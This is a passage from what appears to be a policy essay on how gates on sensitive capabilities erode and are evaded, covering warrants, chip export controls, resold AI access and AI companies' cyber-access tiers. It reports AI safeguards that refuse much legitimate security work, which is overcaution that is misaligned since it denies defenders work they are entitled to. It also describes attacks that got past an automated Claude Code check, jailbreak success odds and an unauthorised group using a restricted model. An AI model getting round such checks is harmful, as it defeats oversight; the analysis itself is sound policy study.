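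The same thing has happened at arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could produce papers. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions that month still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That 4 percent rise was no slower than the average of about 3 percent a month over the previous two years, though one month is little evidence. The blog telescoper (2026) had predicted that large collaborations would get round the cap by having different co-authors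 submit.

Reviewers can use AI too. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses software to turn court filings into a timeline that would take his clerks up to an hour to prepare (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). This could give a judge more time to think about a difficult case. But if software both writes a warrant application and summarises it for the judge, a weak application may be approved without either the officer or the judge having thought hard about it.

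### Warning signs

An overseer can often spot erosion in figures that an agency already has or could easily collect, though each of the signs below can also have innocent causes.

| Sign | Worrying change | Possible innocent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median review time | Falls although cases are as complex as before | Better forms or more routine cases |
| Refusals and required changes | Become rarer as applications increase | Applicants have learned what reviewers need |
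| Share of uses under exceptions | Rises year after year | A real run of emergencies |
| Backlog | Grows, especially for paperwork due after an emergency | A temporary shortage of staff |
| Reasons copied word for word | Appear in many unrelated cases | A standard form for a common situation |

A single figure is hard to interpret without earlier ones. Utah's quick reviews, for example, are not clear evidence of decline, because the reviews that researchers timed in 1980 were even quicker. The signs also need to be considered together. When applications surge, careful reviewers build up a backlog while careless ones keep up by reading less, so an overseer who looked only at the backlog might conclude that the careless reviewers were doing better.

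Copied reasons are easy to find by computer. de Figueiredo and colleagues reproduce examples of the "form" affidavits that officers use for drunk-driving blood tests and other searches. But copied wording will become a less useful sign as AI drafting spreads, because software can word the same thin reason in many ways. It would help to record which applications AI drafted. Some police departments cannot tell, because officers paste AI drafts into their reports without disclosing it, according to Criminal Legal News. Police officials in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had "no way to search for these".

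Planting known bad requests, as in the Claude Code study, measures how many get past reviewers, which none of these figures does. A police department could test its own supervisors this way by adding a few unfounded requests to their queue. It could hardly submit false affidavits to a judge, but a court could have a second judge decide a sample of real applications without knowing the first judge's decisions.

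### What has restored worn procedures

Asking less often can make people pay attention again. One academic medical centre's software produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, and a later review found 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, this reduced the number of alerts by 75 percent, and doctors accepted more of them. If the new criteria kept all the significant alerts, about one alert in three was worth reading, up from one in twelve. But selective criteria may also remove a few alerts that matter.

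Anthropic largely replaced the human reviewer with an automated check, which since August 2026 has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check blocks risky commands and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It also ignores users' broadest exemption rules. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study, and its performance did not decline during a session.

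Repetition does not make software less attentive, but software has other weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote attacks designed to get past the check, which still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Because the same check reviews every user's commands, an attack that gets past it once may work in many places.

The FBI's exigent letters ended only after outsiders exposed them. Fine, the inspector general, judged the FBI's own attempts to fix the problem before March 2007 "seriously deficient". After he published his first report that month, the FBI stopped the letters, issued clear rules for real emergencies and trained its staff. It also moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices, which made it less convenient to ask them for records informally. It eventually deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the phone numbers listed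 in the exigent and blanket letters.

The new Minuteman panels restored the missing step by requiring an unlock code that came only with a launch order, so crews could no longer save time by skipping it. This approach suits a procedure with one clear condition, but the FBI could not have used hardware to determine whether an emergency was real.

### How bans wear down

Bans wear down when officials stop enforcing them or add exemptions. Both happened to the Air Force's two-man rule, which forbade anyone to be alone with nuclear weapons or their controls. According to Blair, missile crews slept on duty in violation of the rule, and the Air Force knowingly allowed it. In the 1970s Strategic Air Command decided to let one crew member nap while the other kept watch, so that it could save money by employing fewer crews. It installed the new lock panels to make up for that exemption.

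arXiv never officially accepted review articles, but its moderators let them in at their discretion. The Decoder reports that arXiv began enforcing the rule when AI-generated reviews flooded its computer science section. Other bans are hard to enforce from the start. In 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain obvious AI errors. A recent study had found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* reports that Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, approved of the aim but doubted that punishment could work on such a scale.

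Exemptions to a ban are often easy to see because someone has to write them down. New Orleans' council, for example, had to vote before police could use face recognition for violent crimes. Failure to enforce a ban is harder to detect than a weakened procedure, because there are no applications, review times or refusals to count. An overseer would have to look for the forbidden activity itself.

However, a worn procedure can do damage that a neglected ban does not. A signature from a judge or supervisor makes a search look properly examined even if the signer barely read the request, and a judge's signature can keep the evidence usable in court. An officer who breaks a neglected ban has no such approval to point to. But officials can revive a neglected ban without warning, and may do so only against people they dislike.

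## How users go round a gate

Even a procedure at full strength binds only the people who go through it. If a judge refuses a warrant for someone's location records, the agency may be able to buy similar records from a company. Users who are turned away may find another seller, go to another place, use another person's permission or settle for a substitute.

The extent to which users go round a gate is hard to measure, as it was with San Francisco's borrowed face recognition searches, because most available figures count only the people or goods that took a detour, not everyone the gate turned away.

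### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising firms, and data brokers sell such records to customers including government agencies. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which was buying phone location data that included Americans' records, told Senator Wyden in January 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to purchased data. Instead of a warrant, its staff needed internal approval to search the Americans' records, which they had received five times in two and a half years.

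A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence studied such purchases across the intelligence agencies. Its report, written in January 2022 and declassified in June 2023, concluded that the agencies were buying a large amount of data. Some of it was sensitive information about nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have collected only by targeting a particular person, if at all. The panel recommended that agencies catalogue their purchases, which suggests that nobody knew how much data they were buying in total.

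Location data bought from a broker is an imperfect replacement for records obtained with a warrant. The broker only has data from phones whose apps share their location, and usually lists each phone under an advertising code instead of a name. But the buyer doesn't need a suspect or a judge's approval, and one purchase can cover millions of people.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data that they would need a warrant to demand, but the Senate never voted on the bill. In May 2024 the intelligence director's office told agencies to add safeguards for sensitive purchased data, but did not forbid the purchases. The *Chatrie* ruling of June 2026 concerned records that police had demanded from Google, so it does not settle whether police need a warrant to buy such records. The pending renewal of Section 702 is probably reformers' next chance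 to restrict these purchases.

### Chips in another country

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 such chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Until January 2026, officials refused licences by default, which made the procedure close to a ban. They now consider some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

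Some buyers turned to smugglers. Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. The Financial Times put sales on China's black market at $1 billion, according to The Blaze's *$1B worth of cutting-edge AI chips from NVIDIA* (2025). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips and $1 billion about 33,000. A single developer with all 33,000 could train a frontier model, but smuggled chips presumably go to many buyers.

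Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centres abroad, using chips that never entered China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, a Chinese technology group. The House Select Committee on China lists dependence on foreign cloud computing as one result of China's weakness in chipmaking. There are no good public figures for how much computing power Chinese firms rent this way.

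The US government has been extending its controls to cover these workarounds. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A further rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries, according to the department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026).

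Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip capability. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A frontier training run needs far more. A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several linked data centres, because the rule counts their combined computing power.

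Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the department thinks buyers there may divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule depends heavily on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese customer that hides behind another company may still be hard to catch.

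### Resold and stolen AI access

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, and people there have no procedure for earning permission. Resellers who have access abroad sell it to them. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants resell access all day. Resellers advertise openly and take payment through ordinary Chinese payment apps.

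Resellers pass customers' requests to the American companies through servers known as relays. The security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays. If all 80,000 were as busy as these, they would serve about a million addresses. This estimate is very rough because an address is not a person, one person may use several relays, and this group may be unusually busy.

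*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the published code for papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an online connection, 21 had used at least one unofficial reseller. Tracing those resellers to other projects turned up 17 such services and 187 papers that used them. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that the customers also include students, programmers and hobbyists. Most are probably doing nothing more dangerous than their counterparts in countries where access is allowed.

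Resold access often costs 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, according to Qian. Some Chinese developers told her the real profit comes from selling records of customers' conversations, which other companies could use to train models. Nobody has confirmed how common this is.

Criminals sell stolen accounts at similar discounts. Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill came to nearly $1 million. One batch of stolen data, released in August 2026, came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of working logins for technology and AI services. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against such theft, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) also reports large losses, with victims'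 fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stolen access also makes the audit log misleading, because the recorded name is the victim's.

Anthropic has tightened its checks several times. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported regions, wherever they operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. Qian argues that each new check has created a business in getting round it, and that resellers can replace a closed account within hours. Access can leak even when only a small group of users is approved, as happened with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026.

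Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the AI companies, which can block them. Feldman and two co-authors argue that the US government also has the legal tools to pursue resellers. Cutting off resellers' payments could be difficult. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40 of the 100 resale services it surveyed accepted cryptocurrency. The other 60 might be easier to pressure through banks and payment apps, but some of those banks and apps are Chinese. Qian sees little enthusiasm in Beijing for keeping developers away from American models.

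AI developers also use false accounts, often for distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Someone reviewing accounts one at a time could easily mistake that for a busy programmer's work, so a company has to look for patterns across accounts.

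### Open-weight models as a substitute

A user who runs an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's permission. The largest ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, and Barnett writes that a few specialised chips can run a model that took thousands of them to train. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could find and delete every copy.

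The substitute may be only months behind the gated model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it put the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at about seven months since 2023. The two figures cover different sets of models, though by then most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese. Both are old for such a fast-moving field. The lag in a particular dangerous skill may also differ from the lag in general ability, since GLM-5.2 had matched leading American models in two firms' cybersecurity tests by the summer of 2026.

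A gate on a closed model only delays anyone who can wait for the next open-weight release. The delay is several months, which may be enough time to fix software flaws but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat.

Gates influence how substitutes develop. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite the chip controls. Just Security argues that distillation from American models helped produce it, though many people took the release as proof that clever engineering had made the controls ineffective. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls because it lets Chinese developers draw on the abilities of American models.

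A tighter gate on closed models can also hold back open-weight ones. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it says matches others three or four times the size. If that is right, the delay may matter less than it seems.

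### What a detour costs

Such evasion would make controls pointless only if nearly everyone turned away got much the same result elsewhere with little expense or effort. This is not true of the chip controls. In June 2026, after years of smuggling and remote access, *Adversarial Distillation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described China's deficit in computing power as "large and growing".

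Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that it expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.AI's sources thought the November rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the industry losing several of its usual workarounds at once.

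These forecasts come from unnamed people and were made only days after the rule took effect, and a company that wants a rule relaxed has reason to exaggerate the damage. There is some early market evidence. The price of renting Nvidia's B300, a recent chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The 7 percent fall could have other causes, but Chinese customers seem to have been a substantial part of the market.

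Users who go round a gate by buying access from a reseller may pay less but get a worse service. Zhang and colleagues compared three resellers with the official services. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official service, but only about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers also checked 24 resold models by comparing their answers with the real models' typical responses, and 11 failed. Some sellers had probably substituted a different model. Of the 17 services in the wider survey, four had shut down by the time the researchers finished.

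A reseller's customers cannot easily tell what they are getting, and the reseller can read everything they send. This may not matter to a student with a homework problem, but someone planning a crime has more to lose, since he depends on the model's answers and has given a record of his plans to a stranger who might sell it or blackmail him. The risks of using a reseller may therefore deter some misusers more than they deter honest customers.

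The earlier model assumed that determined misusers do as much harm by a detour as through the gate. Suppose instead that those who take a detour do only half as much. Under friction, five of the ten determined misusers pass the gate and 2.5 take the detour, which together does as much harm as 6.25 passing the gate. Under a ban, five take the detour and do as much harm as 2.5 passing the gate. The ban therefore prevents the harm of 3.75 more misusers than friction does, up from 2.5 in the earlier model, and the threshold above which the ban is better falls from 3,528 units of harm per misuser to 2,352. Poor detours make both controls more effective, but they help the ban more because more people take them under a ban.

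### Whether bans are harder to evade

All four routes also work against bans. The American companies' refusal to serve China is a ban, and it has produced a large resale market. Police under a face recognition ban asked neighbouring forces to run searches. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, which Gomes cites, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

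Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves people from places where someone can audit their use to places where hardly anyone can. A procedure gives honest users a reason to stay where they can be audited. Under BIS's January 2026 chip-licensing rule, for example, an exporter must list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. The foreign buyer must have procedures for keeping out unauthorised users, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment. Officials would have less opportunity to gather this information if they refused every application.

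Keeping honest users in an official procedure also makes it easier to find those who intend serious harm. Suppose a relay has 1,000 customers, 20 of whom intend such harm. An investigator who picks a customer at random has a 2 percent chance of finding one of the 20. If the official procedure draws away 900 of the 980 honest customers, 100 customers remain and the chance rises to 20 percent.

A supervised alternative works only if honest users prefer it. A student who can buy access from a reseller for a tenth of the official price may keep doing so even if Anthropic would approve her, so an AI company might also have to lower its price. Some of the people companies most want to keep out, such as developers planning to distil a model, could also pass as ordinary customers. Gomes concedes that people set on avoiding oversight will continue to do so even when offered a supervised alternative.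 They may be few, but they probably include many of the most dangerous users.

A ban has a different advantage for investigators, because any sign of use is suspicious when nobody may use the capability. Team Cymru could not read the requests passing through the relays, so it could not tell whether customers were distilling models or writing essays, but it did not need to know because the American companies forbid both from China. If the companies approved some Chinese users, an investigator would first have to find out whether a given user had permission. Similarly, if some shipments were licensed, smugglers could forge a licence or pass off an illegal shipment as part of a legal one, which they could not do under a complete ban.

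How much this helps depends on how many people break the ban and how visible they are. If only a handful of laboratories could want a certain virus, an order for its genetic material from anyone else is worth checking by telephone. When perhaps a million addresses connect to relays, using one is a poor clue, and no company could investigate them all. The advantage is also small against an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, where an investigator may have nothing to see.

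Barnett, who works at a research institute in Berkeley, wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development later, and for that they would need to know where the chips are. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and he thinks their wide spread could be practically irreversible. Licences that draw buyers into known data centres would preserve more of that option than a ban that drives them to smugglers. But licences could also let Chinese developers have more chips in total, so a government has to decide how much extra computing power to allow in exchange for the records.

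## How AI companies gate their most dangerous capabilities

At the start of 2026, AI companies tried to prevent hacking with their models mainly by refusing suspicious requests, whoever sent them. But a defender and an attacker can make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A company that judges only the request has to help both or refuse both. Over the year, the leading companies therefore began checking who was asking. They set up trusted access programmes, which give verified users capabilities that the companies block for the public.

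### From refusing requests to checking users

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February as a pilot for GPT-5.3-Codex, its best model at hacking at the time. Security workers could verify their identity to use it for riskier work, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. Even verified users could not use it to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission.

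Anthropic set up a much tighter gate in April. Its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at programming that it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and Anthropic decided not to release it. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. They could then fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to him. Anthropic chose the partners itself and had no formal application process, so everyone else was banned from using the model. Anthropic meant the ban to be temporary, which made it a delay to give defenders time to prepare.

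In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so partners are at most about 0.1 percent of that number. Anthropic also wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a public release.

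A week later Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with less precise controls. Fable 5 passed risky-looking questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* cites an Anthropic manager who acknowledged that some legitimate security work might also be rerouted.

OpenAI offered access more widely. In May it launched Daybreak, which included a general model, a version for verified defenders and a more permissive one for specialised work such as authorised attack tests, as CyberScoop reported. In August it added two tiers, Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue was meant as the starting point for most defenders.

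On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI withheld the model's most advanced hacking functions from the public, giving them to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to members of Daybreak Blue.

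In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick the public version of Astra, the model refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also runs separate filters, so the real chance should be lower, but because people can try repeatedly, a company has reason to monitor accounts as well as single requests. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

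### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected organisations through Glasswing, and relaxed the filters on less capable models for security teams that applied to its Cyber Verification Program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the company was merging the two schemes. The new programme matters to many defenders because, according to Anthropic, the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

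Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the programme's three tiers in detail. A red team is a group that attacks systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank-transfer networks |
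| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every applicant must prove their identity. An individual needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access then describe their security work, accept the terms and confirm that they use basic login security.

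For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that it can check independently. A company's own red team might provide the company's current security certificate and the testers' professional qualifications. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and must explain what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government, which also issued its own orders about such models in 2026. Glasswing's members are moving into the Specialized Access tier and do not need new approval for current models.

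Some uses are prohibited in every tier, regardless of the user's evidence or government backing. They include extortion, mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage and election interference. The ban on extortion doesn't hinder honest users, but the ban on denial-of-service attacks may hinder them slightly, since some testers legitimately flood a client's website with traffic to see whether it copes.

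The programme therefore combines prohibition with every main form of friction.

| Requirement | Type of control |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's approval, based on identity and evidence | Outside authorisation, in effect a licence for a line of work |
| The US government's part in Specialized reviews | Outside authorisation |
| Separate approval to use the models on work for customers | Outside authorisation, plus sign-off by a company officer |
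| Permission for each attack test from someone in charge of the systems | Sign-off for a company's own red team; outside authorisation if a client owns the systems |
| An administrator's choice of who gets the limited seats | Sign-off |
| Data retention and human review of conversations that software flags | Log |
| Review times, and seven days before a refused applicant can reapply | Delay |
| Secure logins, expiring access keys and company-controlled devices | Technical barrier |
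| Rules against extortion and the other forbidden uses | Prohibition |

Permission for each attack test is the closest thing here to a warrant. But Anthropic only asks a company's red team to confirm that it gets this permission, and does not approve each test itself. If a tester attacks the wrong system, Anthropic has to notice from the conversation.

The prohibitions depend on the log in the same way. An extortionist has to break into a system before he can threaten anyone, and until then his requests may look just like those made in an authorised test. Anthropic also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule catches only people who reveal their intent.

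The log is incomplete, however, because organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work in the programme. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. This would protect confidential details about unfixed flaws, but users would then hold the record meant to check them, much as police departments hold the logs of their own number-plate searches. The record's value as a check would depend on whether Anthropic's reviewers could still read the flagged conversations.

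### Three applicants

Suppose a freelancer earns rewards by finding flaws in companies' software. To apply for Anthropic's approval, she needs a paid Claude plan, her passport and a phone, and she should hear back in two days. Anthropic counts independent bug hunting as internal use, so she doesn't need separate approval for each company whose software she examines. Once approved, she can use the models to study malware and confirm that a flaw is real.

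She may still have trouble proving how serious the flaw is. Companies often pay more for a bug if the finder supplies a working exploit. But exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals, so she faces a prohibition on this part of her work.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. They blocked 46 in the Defense tier and none in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Anthropic would also need to test defensive tasks to find out how often the filters hinder people like the bug hunter.

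A small testing firm has to prove more than an established competitor, which may need only one document, such as a testing accreditation. If the small firm has no such proof, it must have been a registered business for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with recognised qualifications and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. It must also attest that it runs background checks and that its testers work on devices it controls.

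If the firm gets Red Team Access from Anthropic, its testers can attack only the firm's own systems. The firm must then apply to offer a managed service, in which its staff run the model and customers get only the finished work. That review takes about another week, so the whole process should take three weeks by Anthropic's targets. But reviews for the Red Team tier are running late because of high demand, and Anthropic doesn't say how late. A client who wants a test this month may go to the larger competitor. Frazier complains about this pattern, in which procedures favour whoever has the most time and money.

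The third applicant is an impostor who wants to break into companies and demand a ransom. He may well get Defense Access if he shows his real passport and invents some security work, because AI makes it easy to write a plausible description. But Anthropic would then have his name and, unless an exemption applied, a record of what he asked. He would still face filters like those that blocked 46 of the 50 attack tasks.

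Easy entry to the Defense tier is therefore less alarming than it sounds. To get Red Team Access, an impostor would need a business, qualified testers or a credential that someone outside the firm could confirm. Most criminals would probably find it simpler to use a resold account or an open-weight model.

A state intelligence service is harder to screen out, since it could plausibly control a genuine security company with everything on the list. The early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic may refuse an organisation that someone could compel to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious if the organisation's customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. These judgments may keep out a hostile service, but they will also exclude some honest companies because of where they are or whom they work for.

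### Many flaws found, few known to be fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

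In October Anthropic raised the total to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) notes that the 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check the count, because most of the flaws are in partners' systems or still secret. Security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company is asking people to trust it.

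Finding a flaw does not protect users until someone fixes it. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Most of the bugs were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing a flaw, so more fixes were likely to follow.

Few of Anthropic's open-source findings have been publicly marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger of these findings. On 2 November the company reported 37,966 findings, of which it had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. That was only 15 more fixes than on 8 September, although the number of findings had grown by almost 12,000.

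The 217 fixes are 0.6 percent of all the findings, but many of the findings are unverified. Excluding duplicates and findings that Anthropic has withdrawn, 5,276 public findings remain, of which 4.1 percent are marked as fixed. Even that rate is probably too low. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Mozilla fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the whole ledger lists as fixed, so the ledger evidently omits much of what partners do. It is better evidence of trouble in volunteer projects than of failure across Glasswing.

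Volunteers have also had to sort through false alarms. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic, short of people to check its findings, has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He judged 19 not to be security flaws and six to be real but minor. Curl is old and closely studied, so the reports may be more useful to other projects.

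VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, so the low count doesn't show whether defenders needed the head start. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that, although partners had found many vulnerabilities, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The gate gave defenders some months in which fewer attackers had such tools, but a shortage of people to write and install fixes limited what they could do with that time.

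### Defenders who could not get in

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how much legitimate work its safeguards block. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. Hugging Face's trouble in July shows how such friction can affect an emergency response, when even a two-day review would be too slow.

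Defense Access is now much easier to get than Mythos was under Glasswing. In early October Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days, and it has since cut its target for Defense Access to two days. It also gives qualified applicants Defense Access while it considers their requests for a higher tier. This is a sensible way to handle a backlog, since testers waiting for permission to attack systems can begin defensive work in the meantime.

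### The leak on the first day

A handful of people in a private online chat group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had used the model since then and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. They reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

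The episode did no known harm, but it is worrying that the unauthorized group could keep using the model for two weeks. Either nobody had spotted them in the logs or Anthropic had not managed to shut them out. They became known because they talked to a reporter, which a spy or criminal would not do. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that Anthropic had not given access at that time to CISA, the federal agency that helps protect critical American infrastructure.

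David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The seat limits that Anthropic later adopted reduce this risk but cannot remove it. If 200 organisations each fill 25 seats, 5,000 people have access. If each person has an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of sharing it with an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent.

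Gating access is still worthwhile even if some of it leaks, because a leak to a handful of people is much less dangerous than a public release. But a company should expect leaks and prepare to catch them quickly. Company-controlled devices and short-lived access keys, both now required for Red Team and Specialized Access, should make borrowed access harder to use and quicker to expire.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

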